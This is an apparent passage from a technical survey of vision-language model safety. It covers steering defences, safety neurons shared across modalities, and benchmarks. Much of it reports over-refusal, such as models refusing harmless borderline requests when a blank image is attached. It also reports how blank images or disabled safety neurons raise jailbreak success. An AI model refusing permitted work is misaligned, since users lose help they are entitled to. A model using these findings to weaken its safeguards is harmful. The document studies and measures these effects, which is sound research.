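$$C_m u = \kappa\, C_b u,$$

and CARE keeps the 256 with the largest ratio $\kappa$. A harmless input loses whatever it has along these directions, so CARE has no equivalent of NullSteer's guarantee. It adds back a benign reference activation to limit the damage.

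CARE builds one harmful subspace from image tokens and another from text tokens, then blends the two corrections. On Qwen2.5-VL, this lowered ASR on MM-SafetyBench from 36.3% to 8.7%. ASR was 26.7% with only the text subspace and 17.5% with only the image subspace. The gap between the two was wider on adversarial images in the toxicity test, where ASR was 46.1% with text alone, 15.5% with images alone, and 4.6% with both. Text directions therefore missed much of the harm in these images, although CARE removes directions of harmful variation, whereas MARS adds a refusal direction. CARE also lowered Qwen2.5-VL's MM-Vet score by 5.7%.

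## Ten models compared: does the text or the image trigger refusal?

CARE lowered the attack success rate most when it corrected for harm in text and harm in images separately. A VLM might have separate mechanisms for refusing harmful text and harmful images, or a single mechanism that images activate less reliably. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (August 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues examined ten models to find out which. They first varied the text and the image independently to see which one determines whether a model refuses, then searched for the individual neurons responsible.

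### Three queries and eight image conditions

The researchers began with 1,873 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench and HarmBench. After a quality check, they kept the 472 that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. They tested each request in 24 versions, combining three kinds of text with eight image conditions, which gave about 11,300 inputs per model.

The text was the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral query asking for the steps of the activity in the image. The image conditions were no image, a white square, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a picture of the harmful activity, and the harmful request shown in plain type, in handwriting or on a poster. The neutral query isolates the effect of the image because its wording never changes and only the image can make the request harmful.

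Six of the ten models came from adding vision to a finished language model: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, three sizes of Qwen3-VL and two of InternVL3.5. Li and colleagues class the other four as natively multimodal: Qwen3.5-9B with and without written reasoning ("thinking"), GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Gemma-4-31B.

GPT-4o judged whether each reply was a refusal. Under its instructions, refusals included warnings without harmful details and vague replies that avoid the request. The judge's prompt includes the query and the reply but not the image, which is a weakness when the query is neutral. If a model mistakes a harmful picture for a harmless scene and lists the steps of a harmless activity, its reply is neither a refusal nor harmful compliance, but the judge has to label it as one or the other.

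### When the models refused

The table gives refusal rates for the most informative combinations.

| Model | Harmful text, no image | Harmful text, harmful picture | Unrelated question, ordinary photo | Unrelated question, harmful picture | Neutral query, harmful picture | Neutral query, written request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 76.9% | 18.4% | 18.6% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
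| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 37.1% | 41.6% | 56.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.1% | 17.7% | 25.4% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 96.8% | 8.8% | 24.8% | 88.7% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.1% | 10.8% | 17.5% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 97.5% | 10.8% | 17.5% | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 87.4% | 7.1% | 8.4% | 55.4% | 87.1% |
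| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 19.2% | 17.4% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 67.8% | 2.2% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

When the text was openly harmful, five models refused more than 90% of requests under every image condition: Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, both versions of Qwen3.5, and Gemma. The rates are high partly because the researchers selected requests that most of the models refuse. Still, adding a blank image lowered refusal by at most 7.4 points on any model tested here, whereas in the CMRM study it raised the attack success rate on the older LLaVA-1.5-7B from 2% to 57%.

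Li and colleagues name two exceptions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-2B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of harmful requests without an image but only 76.9% with a harmful picture. In about half of the cases where it switched to complying, it mentioned the image first. With an ordinary photograph it still refused 90.9%, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that pictures weaken refusal more when they match the request. Qwen3-VL-2B refused least often when there was no image. GLM and InternVL3.5-8B are milder exceptions. GLM's refusal rate fell 11.4 points with a harmful picture, and InternVL3.5-8B's fell 11.3 points with a handwritten request.

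When a harmful image was paired with an unrelated harmless question, nine models refused less than 26% of the time, and Qwen3-VL-2B refused 41.6% of the time. A model can safely answer a harmless question that has nothing to do with the image, so the low rates aren't a safety failure. Harm in the image also didn't cause most of the refusals. Averaged over the ten models, a harmful image raised the refusal rate by only about 4 points compared with an ordinary photograph. Qwen3-VL-32B had the largest increase, at 16 points.

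With the neutral query, refusal rose to between 10.4% and 93.4% for harmful pictures and between 61.7% and 100% for written requests. The researchers conclude that refusal depends mainly on text, and that images trigger it largely by giving the model harmful words to read. But the gap could instead reflect how clearly the request is conveyed, since a picture may only suggest what a written request states. Four models also refused about 89% or more of the harmful pictures, even though the query was neutral. The study gives no refusal rate for the same query with ordinary photographs, so some of these refusals may be reactions to the query itself.

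In this test, written reasoning was associated with much lower refusal of harmful pictures. Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% of them, but its thinking version refused only 50.8%. The two versions refused openly harmful text at almost the same rate.

How much the image matters evidently depends on what the user asks. A harmful image changes little when the question doesn't refer to it, but in some models it is enough to trigger a refusal when the user asks how to do what it shows.

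### How to find a safety neuron

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Li and colleagues define a neuron as a single number that one of these parts computes, and a safety neuron as one whose activation causes the model to refuse harmful inputs. The idea comes from work on text models, where *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) tested such neurons by copying their activations from a safety-trained model into a version without that training as that version generated its reply.

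A model of this kind has about a million neurons, too many to test one by one. The researchers first narrowed them down by comparing harmful requests that the model refused with safe ones that it answered. For each neuron $n$, they divided the difference between its average activations by its typical spread $s_n$:

$$d_n = \frac{\bar a_n^{\text{harmful}} - \bar a_n^{\text{safe}}}{s_n}.$$

They scored each neuron by the absolute value of $d_n$, with the sign of the neuron's weight in a linear probe, and kept neurons whose score was more than three standard deviations from their layer's average. This left around 2,000 candidates per model, and they ran a causal test on the 500 with the most extreme scores.

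In the causal test, the researchers replaced one neuron's activation with its average on safe requests, as if the input had looked safe to that neuron. They then measured how far the probability of starting the reply with a refusal word fell, averaged over 250 harmful requests. Almost any change to a model shifts its output a little, so they did the same with 300 control neurons and computed

$$Z_n = \frac{\overline{\Delta P}_n - \mu_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}.$$

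Suppose replacing a control neuron lowers the refusal probability by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002. A neuron whose replacement lowers it by 0.011 then has $Z_n = 5$. A correction for multiple tests limits the expected share of false positives among the confirmed neurons to 5%.

When a neuron stops working, others can take over its role, which researchers call self-repair. Li and colleagues looked for these backups by holding the confirmed neurons at their safe averages and repeating the whole search, for up to three rounds. The first round found only 38% to 78% of the text safety neurons.

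The text search used 900 harmful requests and 900 everyday ones. The image search used 2,417 harmful and 2,417 safe images, all with the neutral query. The searches found between 48 and 130 text safety neurons per model, 88 on average, mostly in the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, but at most nine visual ones, and none in Gemma or GLM. GLM's result means little because the model refused only 5.7% of the harmful images. Gemma's is more informative because the model refused over 90% of them, yet no single neuron passed the test.

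Most visual neurons didn't generalise. The only one in Qwen2.5-VL lowered refusal by 40 points on held-out images from the same collection, but had no effect on the 472 requests of the main test. The researchers suspect that these neurons respond to surface features of the collection, where 82.5% of the harmful images came from one dataset, BeaverTails-V.

### Switching the neurons off

The study tests whether the text and visual sets share neurons by switching off one set and measuring refusal on both kinds of harm. It doesn't count how many neurons the two sets have in common. The table shows refusal rates before and after the switch-off, with the harmful-text column averaged over all eight image conditions.

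| Model | Harmful text: text neurons off | Neutral query, harmful picture: text neurons off | Neutral query, harmful picture: visual neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.8% → 12.8% | 62.1% → 37.6% | 62.1% → 68.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 93.0% → 6.0% | 56.3% → 30.0% | 56.3% → 80.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.3% → 87.2% | 89.2% → 74.7% | 89.2% → 96.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.0% → 70.0% | 88.7% → 63.1% | 88.7% → 94.3% |
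| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.3% → 90.3% | 93.4% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 94.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 97.9% → 57.9% | 50.8% → 41.6% | 50.8% → 56.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 88.3% → 45.2% | 57.8% → 44.2% | 57.8% → 55.7% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 89.3% → 40.4% | 55.4% → 31.1% | 55.4% → 48.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.4% → 71.7% | 89.1% → 62.7% | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 72.5% → 7.5% | 10.4% → 10.6% | – |

Switching off the text neurons lowered refusal of harmful text by 43 points on average. It had little effect on general ability, as accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested.

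Li and colleagues emphasise the asymmetry between text and images, but the middle column also shows overlap between them. Intervening on neurons identified from text alone lowered refusal of harmful images in nine of the ten models, by 9 to 33 points. In Qwen3.5-9B, the effect was larger for harmful images than for harmful text. This supports the hypothesis that harmful text and harmful images can activate a common refusal mechanism.

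Switching off the visual neurons had no consistent effect on refusal and often raised it. But the comparison is uneven, with about 88 text neurons against nine or fewer visual ones. Switching off nine text neurons, or 88 random ones, would show how much of the difference comes from the number of neurons.

Some text neurons may control the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. The search measured the probability of refusal words, so it favoured neurons that produce them. On a separate set of harmful text requests, switching off Gemma's text neurons lowered refusal by 23.5 points when the researchers counted stock refusal phrases, but by only 2 points when GPT-4o judged the responses. Gemma was mostly still refusing, but with different wording. In Qwen3-VL-2B the two measures nearly agreed, at 22.5 and 21 points.

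### SafeNexus: neurons shared by text, images and audio

A month earlier, *SafeNexus* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reported a small set of safety neurons shared across modalities. The paper studied three models that take audio as well as text and images: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, VITA-1.5 and MiniCPM-o-2.6.

Their method ranks neurons by how much they contribute to the model's activations. If $\bar a_n$ is a feed-forward neuron's average activation on a set of inputs and $w_n$ is the vector it adds to the layer's output per unit of activation, its importance is

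$$S_n = \lVert \bar a_n\, w_n \rVert.$$

For each modality, Yu and colleagues took the top 3% of neurons in every layer on harmful inputs and removed those that were also in the top 3% on harmless inputs. The shared set contains the neurons that remain for text, images and audio alike:

$$\text{shared} = N_{\text{text}} \cap N_{\text{image}} \cap N_{\text{audio}}.$$

Suppressing the shared neurons raised ASR on a benchmark of harmful text-image pairs from 29.7% to 52.1% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 33.7% to 50.5% in VITA. Suppressing the same number of random neurons raised it by at most one percentage point. Neither intervention hurt performance on ordinary tasks. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) similarly found that masking safety neurons in a Qwen model damaged safety but affected general ability no more than masking random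 neurons did.

The shared neurons account for most of the effect of suppressing the image neurons. Suppressing all of Qwen2.5-Omni's image neurons raised ASR by 29.4 points, and suppressing only the shared ones raised it by 22.4. In VITA, the increases were 17.7 and 16.8 points.

Yu and colleagues also used the shared neurons as a defence. Tripling their activations lowered ASR on the same benchmark to 13.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni, 13.7% in VITA and 18.2% in MiniCPM-o. It also lowered ASR on harmful videos from 30.6% to 13.9% in Qwen2.5-Omni, although the search for these neurons had used no video. Fine-tuning only these neurons usually reduced ASR further, and worked much better than fine-tuning random ones.

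### Why the two studies disagree

The two groups looked for different things, and in different models.

| | Li and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Harmful requests refused, safe requests answered | Harmful and harmless inputs, whatever the reply |
| Selection | Activation differs strongly between the two groups | Top 3% per layer on harmful inputs but not on harmless ones |
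| Causal test | Each neuron separately, then the whole set | The whole set |
| Test of sharing | Switch off text neurons, measure refusal of pictures | Keep neurons that appear in all three sets |
| Intervention | Replace with the average on safe requests | Suppress, triple or fine-tune |
| Outcome | Refusal, judged by GPT-4o | ASR, judged by Qwen3Guard |

The SafeNexus selection is much looser, because a neuron that ranks just inside the top 3% on harmful inputs and just outside it on harmless ones would qualify even if its activation barely changed. For text models, *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) found that ranking neurons by activation was far less accurate than tracing their contribution to the output, at least for identifying neurons a model doesn't need. It also found that two tracing methods picked mostly different neurons, yet both sets could make a model refuse. Two studies can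 therefore find different safety neurons without either being wrong.

A bigger problem is that when Yu and colleagues searched for neurons, they added a written instruction to the harmful inputs saying that the request was harmful and the model should refuse. The harmless inputs had no such instruction. All three harmful sets therefore shared the same sentences, and neurons that respond to those sentences would appear in all three whatever the image or audio contained. The researchers argue that the instruction was needed to activate the relevant neurons because jailbreaks suppress the safety response. Adding a harmless instruction of similar length to the harmless inputs would have been a useful control.

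The suppression results still show that these neurons help prevent harmful answers. But the search may have found neurons that carry out a refusal, rather than neurons that recognise harm in every modality. If so, the studies largely agree, because Li and colleagues also found that text neurons contribute to refusing pictures. They didn't find a small set of neurons that recognises harmful pictures in general.

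### Detecting harm and controlling refusal

A shared refusal mechanism can still respond less strongly to images than to text. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that harmful text activated Qwen3-VL-32B's refusal direction most strongly in the late layers, while harmful images activated it only moderately. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern for video in the *V-DEAL* study. A harmful video with an innocuous question usually moved activations further towards refusal than innocuous text alone, but less far than openly harmful text. By steering with text directions, D'Incà and colleagues showed that the weaker signal can still be useful.

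Li and colleagues also compared text and images by removing whole directions. They used a calculation like CARE's to find the directions that best separate harmful from safe inputs, then removed increasing numbers of them at one layer. The table shows the percentage-point change in Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate after removing these directions and after removing random ones.

| Directions removed | Text | Text, random | Images | Images, random |
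|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

The researchers conclude that text safety is concentrated in about five directions, while visual safety needs at least 50. Subtracting the effect of random directions weakens this conclusion, because it leaves a reduction of 25 points for one visual direction and 28 for 50, so one direction accounts for nearly all of the reduction. On three other models, the visual effect grew considerably between five and 50 directions, but those tests did not include random directions for comparison.

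Another interpretation of the text result is that the five directions separate harmful from safe text but hardly control whether Qwen2.5-VL refuses. Removing them lowered refusal by only 5 points, whereas Arditi and colleagues had eliminated most refusal in text models by removing a single direction at every layer. In GLM, however, refusal fell by 48 points.

*Compositional Unalignment* found that directions could almost perfectly detect harm in requests that are dangerous only because of how the image and text combine, but removing those directions either left refusal largely intact or made the replies incoherent. In text models, *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) found that removing a harm direction at the layer where the harm signal was rising most steeply substantially reduced refusal, while removing it at an early or late layer changed refusal by only 5 to 8 points. A failed removal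 at one layer therefore doesn't prove that a direction has no influence on refusal.

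## False refusals of harmless requests with images

An image can make a model refuse a harmless request even when no defence is running. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent models harmless text requests with and without a blank white image attached. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of borderline requests, which sound risky but aren't, when they came as text alone, and 63% when the image was attached. It refused 2% of neutral requests in both cases.

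A steering defence adds its own false refusals to those that the image already causes, so an evaluation has to measure both.

### Neutral, borderline and topic-matched prompts

The researchers used 100 prompts of each kind. The neutral prompts are everyday instructions from AlpacaEval. The borderline ones come from OR-Bench, which covers subjects such as privacy, self-harm and violence. The topic-matched ones come from JailbreakBench and cover the same topics as its harmful requests. The table gives refusal rates without and with the canvas.

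| Model | Neutral | Borderline | Topic-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 3% → 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 4% → 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 11% → 18% |

Every prompt came with the same blank image, so the image carried no information about any particular request. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as a shift in the refusal threshold. In the two-dimensional example, where the model refuses when the first coordinate is above 2, adding 1 to every first coordinate would move a neutral request from 0 to 1, still well below the threshold, but a borderline one from 1.5 to 2.5. If the models had been refusing because the image was blank, they should have refused the neutral prompts too.

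The 100 borderline prompts covered only deception and harassment because OR-Bench's file lists its prompts by category. The researchers repeated the test with 30 prompts from each of the ten categories. Refusals rose by 52 percentage points on Claude, 36 on GPT-4o mini and 35 on Flash-Lite, so the original sample had slightly understated the effect. The rise varied by topic. Claude's refusals rose by 80 points on deception, from 7% to 87%, but by only 20 points on unethical conduct.

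A line drawing of a rabbit had a similar effect to the canvas on the same three models. The study didn't test photographs, which are what users usually attach.

### Paired tests

Each prompt ran both with and without the canvas, which allows an exact McNemar test. The test ignores prompts whose outcome stayed the same. Let $b$ be the number of prompts that changed from answered to refused, and $c$ the number that changed the other way. If the canvas had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. When $b$ and $c$ differ, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

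$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}.$$

On the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, 32 prompts changed to refusal and none changed the other way ($p \approx 5 \times 10^{-10}$). On Gemma 3 12B, 10 changed to refusal and 1 changed the other way ($p \approx 0.012$). The researchers don't count the Gemma result as significant after correcting for the ten such tests they ran.

They also ran both versions of a comparison in the same job. The models can respond differently to the same prompt on different occasions, even with random sampling turned off, so if the two versions were run on different days, this variation could look like an effect of the image.

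### Is it the server, the length or the image?

A company that hosts a model may add its own safety filter for requests with images. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues ran Gemma 3 12B on Amazon's hosting service and on their own server. The canvas raised refusals from 6% to 13% on Amazon's service and from 5% to 12% on their own server. This rules out a large hosting effect for Gemma, but a 7-point rise is too small to show how much hosting contributes to Claude's 51-point rise. Qwen3-VL-8B provides better evidence that the model itself can cause the effect. Its refusals of borderline prompts rose by 28 to 32 points in three separate runs on the researchers' own server, which had no added filter.

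Input length is another possible cause, which the CMRM study did not test. To test it here, the researchers padded the prompts with harmless filler text. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54% of borderline prompts without padding, 54% with about 2,300 tokens of filler, and 86% with a canvas that took up about as many tokens.

The colour and size of a blank image affected how often some models refused. Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 points higher with a black canvas than with a white one, and Qwen3-VL-8B's was 16 points higher with a large canvas than with a small one. A model might reasonably treat any attachment as a sign of risk if people attach images more often to sensitive requests, but that wouldn't explain these differences. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate varied by only 8 points across all the images, which is compatible with a fixed response to attachments.

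Telling Claude to ignore the image lowered its refusal rate only from 64% to 52%. The same instruction raised refusals from 14% to 47% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose refusal rate had not changed when the image was added. Even with no image attached, a system message telling Flash to disregard any attached file raised refusals from 14% to 40%. Adding any system message accounted for 10 of those 26 points.

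### Older models react the other way

The canvas also prevented some harmful answers. On harmful requests from OR-Bench, Claude's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 18% to 0%, Flash-Lite's from 11% to 5% and GPT-4o mini's from 6% to 1%. False refusals rose even when there was little harm to prevent. Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to only 2% of these requests without an image, but the canvas raised its false refusal rate by 29 percentage points.

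On two older models, the same canvas raised the rate of harmful answers (ASR) from 37% to 76% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 48% to 81% for Pixtral-12B. This agrees with the CMRM study's blank-image results.

Age alone doesn't explain the difference. The canvas had no significant effect on harmful or borderline requests for Qwen2.5-VL-7B or InternVL3-8B. Within the Qwen family, false refusals rose by 8 points on Qwen2-VL, 1 on Qwen2.5-VL and 28 on Qwen3-VL. Each release changed the vision encoder, the training data and the safety training together, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. D'Incà and colleagues found that image activations lean towards refusal, which could explain the effect, but the lean was strongest in a Gemma 3 model, and the canvas hardly affected Gemma 3 12B.

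A steering correction designed on LLaVA-1.5 may therefore target the opposite of the problem a newer model has. JRS-Rem acts only on shifts towards answering, so it would leave these false refusals in place. CMRM subtracts the effect of a blank image whether it shifts the model towards answering or refusing, so it might remove them. Testing CMRM on Qwen3-VL-8B with borderline prompts would be a simple way to find out.

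### MOSSBench: harmless requests with alarming images

A blank canvas shows the effect of having an image at all. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MOSSBench*, tested whether alarming content in an image causes false refusals. Their benchmark has 300 harmless image-text pairs, 100 for each of these triggers:

- Exaggerated risk: something in the picture looks dangerous but isn't, such as a model dinosaur in an exhibit.
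- Negated harm: the picture opposes the harm it shows, as in a poster against domestic violence.
- Counterintuitive interpretation: the request has a harmful reading that no sensible person would choose. In one example, a girl holds a parrot and the user asks whether it is safe to "put it in a cage".

In 2024, Claude 3 Opus refused 76% of these requests in its web version and 31% through its API. GPT-4o refused 2% on the web and 8% through its API. These figures are now out of date, but the gap between the two versions of Claude shows that a product's refusal rate can differ greatly from that of the underlying model.

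A perfect score may be above 0%, because for 9% of the pairs, most of the five people who checked them thought an AI couldn't answer without giving harmful content.

The benchmark also has harmful versions of its requests, which help show whether a defence makes a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just makes it refuse more. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), safety fine-tuning raised refusals of the harmful versions and modestly raised refusals of the harmless ones. A safety prompt steeply raised false refusals in Qwen3-VL but barely affected VisionReasoner. In the DACO study, a safety prompt also increased false refusals on MOSSBench.

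### DUAL-Bench: describing an image that contains a harmful request

Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025), in *DUAL-Bench*, showed 18 models images containing written requests and asked them to "Describe the image". They used 1,200 harmful requests in 12 categories and made a harmless counterpart of each by replacing the dangerous part, such as changing "How to make a bomb?" to "How to make a cake?". The user wants only a description, so the researchers treat a flat refusal as too cautious. They prefer a "safe completion", which describes the image and warns about its content.

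| Model | Refused, harmless text | Refused, harmful text | Safe completion, harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 70.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7% | 70.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.1% | 35.7% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5% | 20.9% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 13.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

The refusal column includes safe completions, which often begin by declining part of the request, so Ren and colleagues subtract them to estimate over-refusal. This lowers GPT-5 Nano's rate from 14.5% to 1.6%, while GPT-4.1's stays at about 70%.

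The researchers' definition of refusal includes replies that leave the task undone because the model misread the text or followed the written request instead of describing the image. They attribute Llama 4 Scout's 12.7% refusal rate on harmless text to these errors, rather than to refusal in the usual sense.

Studies also disagree about when a model should refuse. DUAL-Bench counts a refusal to describe a harmful request in an image as a mistake, but the MARS study counts a refusal to caption an unsafe image as a success. The images differ, since a written question about bombs gives no instructions, while a violent photograph may itself be harmful. Still, a defence that made a model refuse more descriptions could improve its score in the MARS study and worsen it on DUAL-Bench. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that refusing can be a valid choice for some products.

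### Declining because the image doesn't show the answer

If a user asks what a person in a photograph had for breakfast, a good model should respond that the photograph doesn't show this. Suresh and colleagues call this an evidence-based refusal, to distinguish it from safety refusals and from generic refusals, which give no clear reason.

One study tested three models on 900 harmless questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying images. One condition added an instruction to refuse unsafe requests and answer safe ones normally. Placing this instruction before the question raised InternVL3-2B's refusal rate from 13.9% to 27.1%, even though every question was harmless. The rate rose by 6.3 percentage points on InternVL3-8B and didn't change significantly on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

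The safety instruction made the models refuse more harmless questions, though hardly any replies mentioned safety. On InternVL3-2B, safety refusals rose from 0% to 1.3%, evidence-based refusals from 8.6% to 16.0% and generic ones from 5.3% to 9.8%. Safety refusals never exceeded 2.4% on any of the three models. Many of the extra refusals may have been improvements, because the questions had no supportable answer. The researchers didn't report the instruction's effect on answerable questions, which would show whether it causes over-refusal.

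The refusal rate can also stay nearly the same while individual replies change. With the instruction before the question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell by 1.6 points, but 6.3% of its replies changed from answers to refusals and 7.9% changed from refusals to answers.

Steering can also increase refusals that are due to a lack of evidence. Suresh and colleagues computed a direction from unanswerable questions, some refused by the model and others answered. Adding this direction raised refusals by 1 to 15 points in all 21 combinations of model and instruction, while at most 1.1% of replies changed from an answer to a safety refusal. A rise in refusal phrases after steering therefore doesn't show that the model has become more sensitive to harm.

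A model can also learn to sound cautious without learning to recognise missing evidence. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), a model trained on refusals without any blank or mismatched images declined such images less often than one trained with them. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026) separates safety from four other reasons to decline: a false premise, something the image doesn't show, something nobody can know, and a task the model can't perform.

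### Why ordinary benchmarks miss false refusals

Most steering studies use MME, MM-Vet, ScienceQA or MMMU to show that a defence does little damage. These benchmarks contain few borderline requests, so they can fail to detect an increase in false refusals. In Claude's results with the blank canvas, the refusal rate on borderline prompts rose by 51 points, but a benchmark of neutral prompts would have shown no change.

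False refusals also have only a small effect on accuracy. If a model answers a share $s$ of questions correctly and a defence refuses a random share $f$ of them, accuracy falls from $s$ to $(1-f)s$. For a model with 50% accuracy, refusing 2% of questions lowers accuracy by one point, which is easy to mistake for noise. Refusing questions that the model would have got wrong does not change its accuracy.

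In the MARS results, refusals of safe images rose by about 7 points on Molmo2 and 10 points on InternVL3.5, but both models' MMMU scores barely changed.

Fine-tuning can change refusal much more without affecting these scores. Suresh and colleagues raised refusal of unanswerable questions to between 84% and 95% with two training methods. No model's MMMU accuracy changed significantly, and none of the fine-tuned models refused any of 176 requests to describe an image. The extra refusals weren't necessarily wrong, but neither MMMU nor a simple description test would have revealed them.

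The answer format can also hide refusals. MME's yes-or-no questions leave little room to decline. *MMOOC* (2026) paired questions with the wrong images and measured how often models pointed out the mismatch or declined. Qwen3-VL-8B did so for 2% of questions from MME but 79% of open-ended ones. The questions came from different datasets, so format may not explain the whole gap, and GPT-4o did so slightly more often on MME. Still, a yes-or-no test can miss nearly all of some models' tendency to decline. ScienceQA has many questions without images, which can't reveal false refusals caused by images.

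### False refusals at a realistic base rate

MARS's measured refusal rates show how the base-rate problem affects a real gated defence. Suppose that a service receives 10,000 images and 50 of them (0.5%) are unsafe. D'Incà and colleagues measured the refusal rates used in this example for Qwen3-VL when it captioned images from ViSU.

| Images | Number | Refused without MARS | Refused with MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
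| Unsafe | 50 | 7 (14.2%) | 39 (78.5%) |
| Safe | 9,950 | 10 (0.1%) | 219 (2.2%) |

MARS stops about 32 more unsafe captions but adds about 209 false refusals, or 6.5 for each extra unsafe image it refuses. The share of refusals that are correct falls from about 42% without MARS to about 15% with it.

The number of extra false refusals per extra correct one is

$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\Delta_{\text{safe}}}{\Delta_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

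where $\pi$ is the share of images that are unsafe and each $\Delta$ is the rise in the refusal rate. If 5% of images were unsafe, the result would be about 0.6 instead of 6.5. At 0.05% it would be about 65. Whether MARS is worth using depends on this share and on how much worse a harmful answer is than a false refusal.

Using the same calculation, Zhang and colleagues find that if 1% of requests are harmful, a harmful answer would have to be 280 times as bad as a false refusal for the blank canvas to be worthwhile on Claude. But they take the rise in false refusals from borderline prompts, and Claude's refusals of neutral prompts didn't rise. So the figure applies only if $\pi$ is the share of harmful requests among borderline ones, which is probably higher than their share of all traffic.

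The MARS example has a similar limit, because the safe images in ViSU may not resemble the photographs that people send. Refusal rates on a sample of real user requests would give a better estimate.

### What a steering evaluation should report

The results above suggest some additions to the usual table of ASR and utility scores:

- Refusal rates on neutral requests, borderline requests and harmless requests with alarming images. Each request should appear as text alone, with a blank image and, where possible, with a real one, both with and without steering. This separates the effect of the defence from that of the image.
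- Results on harmful versions of the same requests, at several steering strengths. If refusals of harmless and harmful versions rise together, the defence has mainly made the model more cautious.
- The number of replies that changed in each direction, with a paired test or confidence interval.
- The reason for each refusal, including whether the reply refuses and then answers anyway. The judge should see the image, and people should check a sample. Phrase lists aren't enough. The list that *Compositional Unalignment* used to measure over-refusal includes "self-care" and "harm reduction", so it counts some helpful answers as refusals.
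- A definition of the correct response, chosen before testing. This matters most for requests to describe unsafe images.
- How often the gate activates on harmless requests, for defences that have one, since steering can damage an answer without causing a refusal.
- Expected numbers of correct and false refusals at several base rates, with the assumptions stated.

The set of harmless requests also has to be large. If a model refuses none of $n$ independent requests, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. With no refusals in 176 requests, the rate could still be 1.7%, which would mean about 170 false refusals among the 9,950 safe images in the example. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless requests with no refusals.
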